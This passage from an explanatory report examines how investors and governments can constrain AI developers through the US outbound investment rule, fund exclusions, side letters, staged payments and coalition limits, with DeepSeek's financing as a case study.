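The fund asks how many chips the company used and for how long. The answer is 2,000 chips for 60 days. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the total is

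2,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (5.18 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 4.1 × 10²⁴ operations

This is above 10²³ and below 10²⁵. The fund may therefore invest if the company has no military or surveillance plans for the model and is not on certain US government blacklists. The fund must notify the Treasury within 30 days of closing. If it doesn't, the maximum civil penalty is $377,700 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater, according to Mondaq's *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under The Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026). In this case, that would be $40 million.

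With 5,000 chips, the total would be just over 10²⁵, and the deal would be illegal. The fund should also ask about the company's next model, because design work counts as development under the rule.

A pension fund that had put $5 million into the venture fund would not have to notify anyone, because the venture fund is American and must give notice itself. If the pension fund had instead put the $5 million into a Singapore fund that it knew would probably buy Chinese AI companies, its own investment could be covered, in which case it would need the contractual assurance.

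If the Shanghai company later listed its shares, Americans could buy them without telling the Treasury. The same exception covers Z.ai, which the US Commerce Department put on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, in January 2025. Being on that list makes most private American investment in the company illegal under the outbound rule. But Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong a year later, and the rule does not stop Americans from buying them there.

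### The 2025 law and the proposed ban

In December 2025 Congress passed the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act), which put the outbound investment programme into statute. The programme had previously rested on a presidential order. The act also added hypersonic weapons and supercomputing to the technologies it covers, and Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela to the countries. According to Mondaq's *COINS Act Codifies And Expands Outbound Investment Rules*, adding these countries is likely to matter little because US sanctions already restrict most investment there.

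The Treasury proposed new regulations on 22 October 2026 and is taking comments until 7 December. The COINS Act calls for final regulations by 13 March 2027, according to K&L Gates' *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026). Until they take effect, the 2025 rule still applies.

The proposal would replace the table of AI tests with a ban on covered investments in any Chinese company that develops an AI system, regardless of the system's size or purpose. Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026) quotes the Treasury's explanation that "no single measure, benchmark, or threshold is currently sufficient to distinguish advanced models".

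DeepSeek's V3 model supports the Treasury's point. DeepSeek reported that V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token (a fragment of text) and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the product of these numbers, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Under the compute test alone, an American could have invested in DeepSeek, one of China's most capable developers, and notified the Treasury afterwards.

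The ban would also cover companies that build on other people's models. Steptoe's *Treasury Proposes Expanded Outbound Investment Restrictions Under The COINS Act* (2026) says a company would count as a developer if it enhanced a third party's model, for instance by adding software that lets the model act as an agent. Under the 2025 rule, a company has to make much deeper changes to the model to count. The new regulations would not apply to past deals, but they would cover follow-on investments. The venture fund in the example could keep its $20 million of shares but probably not buy more, unless it had already made a binding promise to.

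Most exceptions for passive investors would remain, according to Dechert's *The Outbound Investment Net Widens* (2026). Deals of up to $50,000 would also be newly exempt from notification. National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) says this exemption would not apply to prohibited deals, so it would not help investors in AI.

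The Treasury has begun to punish violations. In July 2026 it fined Amidi, the American parent of the start-up investor Plug and Play, $200,000 for not reporting that a Chinese fund Amidi controlled had put $92,478 into a Shanghai robotics company. The investment itself seems to have been legal. The Treasury found the investment through routine monitoring, according to National Law Review's *Treasury Announces First Civil Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026). The fine was more than twice the investment and about half of the current maximum.

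### What the rule leaves out

The result of the $20 million deal did not depend on whether the Shanghai company tested its model for dangerous capabilities or could shut it down. The rule is meant to protect US national security from China's use of technology, so it treats careful and reckless Chinese developers the same way and does not restrict investment in American or European developers. Americans may invest freely in France's Mistral, for example, although it scored even lower than DeepSeek in the summer's AI Safety Index.

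The rule could make unsafe development more likely if it removed investors who would have asked about safety. But there is little sign that American venture investors asked about safety in China, and in the survey described earlier, almost no venture firm checked even for human rights problems.

A government could still borrow parts of the design for a safety law. The duty to make a diligent inquiry, the penalty tied to the size of the deal and the assurance for limited partners would work with a different trigger, such as whether an independent auditor had approved a developer's safeguards. That trigger would be much harder to write, because an investor can usually find out in an afternoon where a company has its headquarters, while raters disagree about the quality of a safety framework even after months of work.

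### Funds that have excluded AI-related companies

A fund's board can exclude companies on criteria as broad or narrow as it likes. The Business and Human Rights Centre reports that major pension funds in Norway and Switzerland have divested from makers of controversial weapons, and now also from technology companies that serve the defence industry, such as Palantir. The Centre doesn't say how much they sold.

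Storebrand's sale of Palantir shares is one of the few divestments with a published value. In October 2024 the Norwegian pension provider and asset manager said it had sold about $24 million of the shares because Palantir's work for Israel might put Storebrand at risk of contributing to breaches of humanitarian law and human rights. Palantir was worth about $100 billion, so the sale covered roughly 0.02% of the company. Palantir's share price then roughly quadrupled within a year.

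Norway's sovereign wealth fund, worth about $2 trillion, excludes companies under ethical guidelines set by the government. An independent council recommends exclusions and the central bank decides. In August 2025 the fund excluded the machinery maker Caterpillar and five Israeli banks over their links to the occupied Palestinian territories and Gaza, and the US State Department said it was "very troubled". Norway's finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, then warned that the guidelines might force the fund to sell its shares in Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, which supply cloud services to the Israeli government. In November 2025 parliament suspended new ethical exclusions while a commission reviewed the guidelines.

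Norway's decision suggests that a fund can more easily exclude a supplier that makes up a small part of its portfolio. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet are among the largest holdings of almost any fund that invests worldwide, and selling them would make the fund's returns differ visibly from the market's.

All these decisions concerned war and human rights. No large fund has given loss of control over AI as its reason for any well-known exclusion. A fund that wanted to do so would have to write its own test, and could not rely on a court ruling or a UN report as funds often do when they exclude companies over human rights.

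### Side letters

A fund's policy covers the companies it chooses itself. When a general partner chooses the companies, a pension fund has to put its conditions into a contract, usually a side letter. A side letter is a separate agreement that changes a private fund's terms for one investor. Limited partners already use side letters to negotiate fees and lists of forbidden investments.

Suppose a pension fund has supplied 4% of a $1 billion venture fund, which wants to invest $50 million in a developer. The pension fund's side letter might give it the right to be excused from deals like this. It would then keep its $2 million, but the other investors would each pay about 4.2% more, so the developer would still receive $50 million. A clause that forbids the general partner from making the investment would stop the whole $50 million, but the general partner would be much less willing to sign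 it for an investor with 4%.

The Treasury's outbound rule has given investors a practical reason to ask fund managers for side letters. National Law Review's *United States* (2026) advises institutional investors to check their managers' compliance and, where needed, protect themselves through such letters. A side letter could also include a safety clause, in which the general partner promises not to put a pension fund's money into any developer without a published safety framework, and to report every quarter on whether it has kept that promise.

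The Business and Human Rights Centre recommends five steps for pension funds that are worried about military AI:

1. Make commitments of capital depend on safeguards that keep civilian data apart from military data.
2. Require general partners and large technology companies to report military uses and human rights risks.
3. Write human rights checks into general partners' contracts, from the first valuation of a company to later monitoring.
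4. Set red lines that rule out an investment or lead to divestment.
5. Work publicly with other investors so that these terms become normal.

The reporting terms are probably the easiest to obtain, since they place little burden on a general partner. Separation of data is much harder to obtain. A general partner with 1% of a developer cannot inspect its training data or force it to sign a new contract, so the general partner's promise to the pension fund would mean little unless the developer had made the same promise to the general partner.

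Limited partners who help to run a fund's business can become liable for its debts, so some fear overstepping their role. The organisation replies that asking for reports or exclusions is managing risk, not running the fund. This is convincing for terms agreed in advance, because investors already negotiate many such terms. It is less clear that the argument holds for a pension fund that demands a vote on each AI deal.

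Some pension funds worry that a popular general partner will turn them away. The Business and Human Rights Centre replies that a refusal to be transparent is a warning sign, and that norms shift once several investors make similar requests. A pension fund that loses access may take comfort in the first point, but the general partner will probably still raise the money from other investors. In a boom, such requests will work only if enough large investors make them.

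### Limits on how a developer uses the money

An investor that buys shares directly from a developer can restrict what the developer does with the payment. The difficulty is that a company can move its other money around. If R is the restricted sum and P is what the company would have spent on the permitted purpose anyway, the restriction changes at most

R − P

of the company's spending, and nothing if P is larger than R.

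Suppose a developer plans to spend $2 billion on serving customers and $3 billion on training, and an investor provides $1 billion that the developer may use only to serve customers. The developer covers half the cost of serving customers with this money and moves $1 billion of its own to training. If the investor had instead restricted the $1 billion to independent safety tests, on which the developer had planned to spend $100 million, up to $900 million would have paid for tests the developer had not planned. The developer would also have been far less likely to accept the money.

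The assurance that the Treasury accepts from foreign funds has the same weakness. A foreign fund can promise not to put a pension fund's money into Chinese AI, then invest in Chinese AI with its other investors' money. The pension fund complies with the law, but its commitment still gives the foreign fund's manager more money to work with.

A promise about conduct, such as not releasing any model before an outside tester has finished, applies no matter which funds paid for the training. The investor should therefore attach conditions to what the whole company does, and use spending limits mainly when the permitted purpose would otherwise get very little money.

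### Paying in stages

An investor can also hold back part of the money until the developer meets a condition. In 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank led a funding round of up to $40 billion for OpenAI. SoftBank could have cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI had not changed its corporate structure by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the change in October.

This is good evidence that a developer will accept a demanding condition about how it is run if enough money depends on it. But OpenAI also wanted the new structure, and SoftBank wanted it because it made the investment more valuable. A developer would resist much more strongly if a condition delayed its next model.

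Suppose an investor promises $300 million in three equal payments. It makes the second and third only after an independent auditor confirms that someone at the company can halt a training run. After the second payment, the investor has only $100 million left to withhold, so the developer has less reason to comply as its models become more capable. The investor could counter this by making the last payment the largest. It should also agree with the developer in advance on who judges whether the developer has met the condition, because a developer short of cash has an incentive to say it has.

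Contracts can also weaken investors by limiting their power to vote or sell. When DeepSeek took outside money in 2026, most of its new investors had to forgo voting rights and promise not to sell for five years.

### Has the US rule reduced investment in Chinese AI?

American investors used to be important to Chinese AI companies. In *U.S. Outbound Investment into Chinese AI Companies*, Weinstein and Luong (2023) counted 401 deals with American participants between 2015 and 2021, about 17% of all deals in the sector. These deals totaled $40.2 billion, including money from non-American investors.

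Most of the decline in US venture investment in China came before Biden signed his 2023 order restricting some of that investment. The research firm Rhodium Group put the total across all industries at about $1.3 billion in 2022, down from a peak of $14.4 billion in 2018. Some investors may have left because they expected restrictions, but they also had other reasons, including China's crackdown on its own technology companies, its slower economy and the difficulty of listing Chinese companies in New York.

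Since January 2025 the Treasury has received only about 100 notifications, or five a month across all covered technologies. That number is consistent with a market that had already shrunk, but it does not measure how many deals investors abandoned because of the rule or failed to report. A proper estimate would require comparing investment in Chinese companies just above and below the compute thresholds, but the companies rarely publish how much compute they use.

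### How DeepSeek paid for its models

DeepSeek had no American shareholders and barely depended on the investors that the rule restrains. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, financed it through High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund he had co-founded, and refused outside capital. Less than three weeks after the rule took effect, DeepSeek released R1, the model that made it internationally famous.

In June 2026 DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan, about $7.4 billion, in its first outside funding round. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026) reports that investors put their money into a limited partnership that Liang manages, and that Liang contributed about 20 billion yuan himself. He owned roughly 90% of the company before the round, according to RB.RU's *Разработчик DeepSeek увеличил свою оценку до $50 млрд* (2026). The technology company Tencent and the battery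 maker CATL were among the largest outside investors. These details come from unnamed sources, and The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round* notes that Reuters could not verify them.

China's national AI fund invested about $150 million in the company. This was 2% of the total, but the fund was the only outside investor to receive voting rights, and it did not have to promise to keep its shares. Liang and private Chinese companies supplied nearly all of the money, so the Chinese state did not need to replace American capital on a large scale.

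Investors seem to have competed to join DeepSeek's funding round, even though the company's founder, Liang, had told them he would put long-term research ahead of short-term profit. The reported valuation rose from $10 billion in April to more than $50 billion by June. Liang still aims to build artificial general intelligence, a system that could match people at most intellectual work, according to Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*.

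DeepSeek's $7.4 billion was only about 6% of what OpenAI had raised in March. An analyst quoted in Outlook Business' *China's AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round* (2026) attributes the gap mainly to chips, arguing that DeepSeek has no reason to match its rivals' computing budgets because it cannot buy the best American processors. If he is right, US export controls limit DeepSeek's spending more than US investment rules do. Funding restrictions work best against a company that needs outside money and could spend it freely, and DeepSeek met neither condition when the US investment rule began.

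### Other investors and changes of address

Investors that a restriction doesn't cover can still fund the companies it targets. HSG, one of China's best-known venture firms, was the Chinese arm of the American firm Sequoia until the two split in 2023 amid scrutiny from Congress. HSG kept investing, and Torres Trade Law's *Outbound Enforcement Has Started; Treasury Contacting U.S. Investors* (2025) lists it among the early backers of Manus, a start-up that builds AI agents.

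Manus also shows how a company can try to avoid the Treasury's rule. In April 2025 the American firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Manus, then headquartered in Beijing, and the Treasury reportedly contacted Benchmark about it. Manus built its agent largely on other companies' models, which may have kept it outside the rule, and it moved its headquarters to Singapore within months. The Treasury's proposal would weaken both defences by covering companies that extend a third party's model and by taking a broader view of where a company has its principal place of business, according to National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes Expansion of the Outbound Investment Program* (2026).

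The strongest response to evasion is to get more countries to restrict outbound investment. In 2024 the Treasury reported that the European Commission and the United Kingdom were considering how to address the risks of such investment. But rules in more countries would not have restricted Liang's own money, and they would not cover American savers who own Tencent through an index fund and so share in any profit it makes on DeepSeek.

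### Fiduciary duty

Pension fund managers have a fiduciary duty to act in members' interests. In the United States, federal law requires managers of private workplace pensions to act solely to provide benefits and cover reasonable costs. In January 2025 a federal judge in Texas ruled that American Airlines had breached its duty of loyalty by letting BlackRock's environmental and social goals influence how it ran its staff's retirement plan. He later awarded no damages, because the employees had not shown that they lost money.

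The Business and Human Rights Centre argues that fiduciary duty and responsible investment do not conflict, since major pension funds have already excluded weapons makers. Those exclusions show that the practice can be lawful in some countries, but investors may still miss out on gains. Storebrand sold $24 million of Palantir shares that would have been worth almost $100 million a year later, though the missed gain was tiny for a firm that manages more than $100 billion.

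The size of the exclusion therefore matters a great deal. Suppose AI-related shares make up 49% of the market and return 20% in a year, while everything else returns 5%. A fund that excludes all of them earns 5%, while the market earns about 12.4%. If the AI shares fall by 20% instead, the fund beats the market by about 12 percentage points. Few pension boards could defend a bet of that size on ethical grounds. A fund that excludes one developer with 2% of the market, and spreads the money across the rest of the market, would trail by only about 0.16 percentage points in the year when AI shares rise.

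Under the Law Commission's 2014 guidance on English law, trustees may consider ethical concerns if they have good reason to think that members share them and the decision does not risk significant financial harm to the fund. A narrow exclusion of risky AI companies could meet this test, provided that the trustees asked their members first.

### When investors act together

Competition law is a more serious obstacle to a coalition, because US law bars competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard, alleging that they used their shares in competing coal companies to reduce coal production. A federal judge let most of the case go forward in August 2025. By then several climate alliances of banks and asset managers had lost many of their American members, partly because of legal and political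 pressure.

The same three managers own large stakes in Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft. If they agreed to press all three companies to build fewer data centres, a court might see this much as Texas sees the coal case, as common owners making competitors cut output. An agreement to refuse funding to any developer below a certain safety score could also look like a boycott. A joint request to publish test results carries much less legal risk, because it does not limit what anyone produces or whom anyone funds.

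Funds can reduce the danger by using a public standard written by an outside body and deciding separately whether to invest. The Business and Human Rights Centre suggests that many limited partners ask for similar safeguards, which they can do in this way if each negotiates its own side letter. But a fund then lacks the assurance a boycott would need, because it cannot be sure the others will stick to their restrictions when a popular developer is raising money.

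A legislature can remove this uncertainty by imposing the same restriction on everyone, so political opposition matters a great deal. Congress supported limits on investment in Chinese AI because it saw China as a rival. Limits on investment in an American developer would hurt American shareholders, and opponents would argue that the limits helped China. Norway's parliament retreated when its own guidelines threatened holdings in three American companies. Campaigners reply that past exclusions began when teachers, nurses and public servants objected to how their savings were invested. Such objections can persuade a single pension board, and a condition in a private side letter may attract no political attention.
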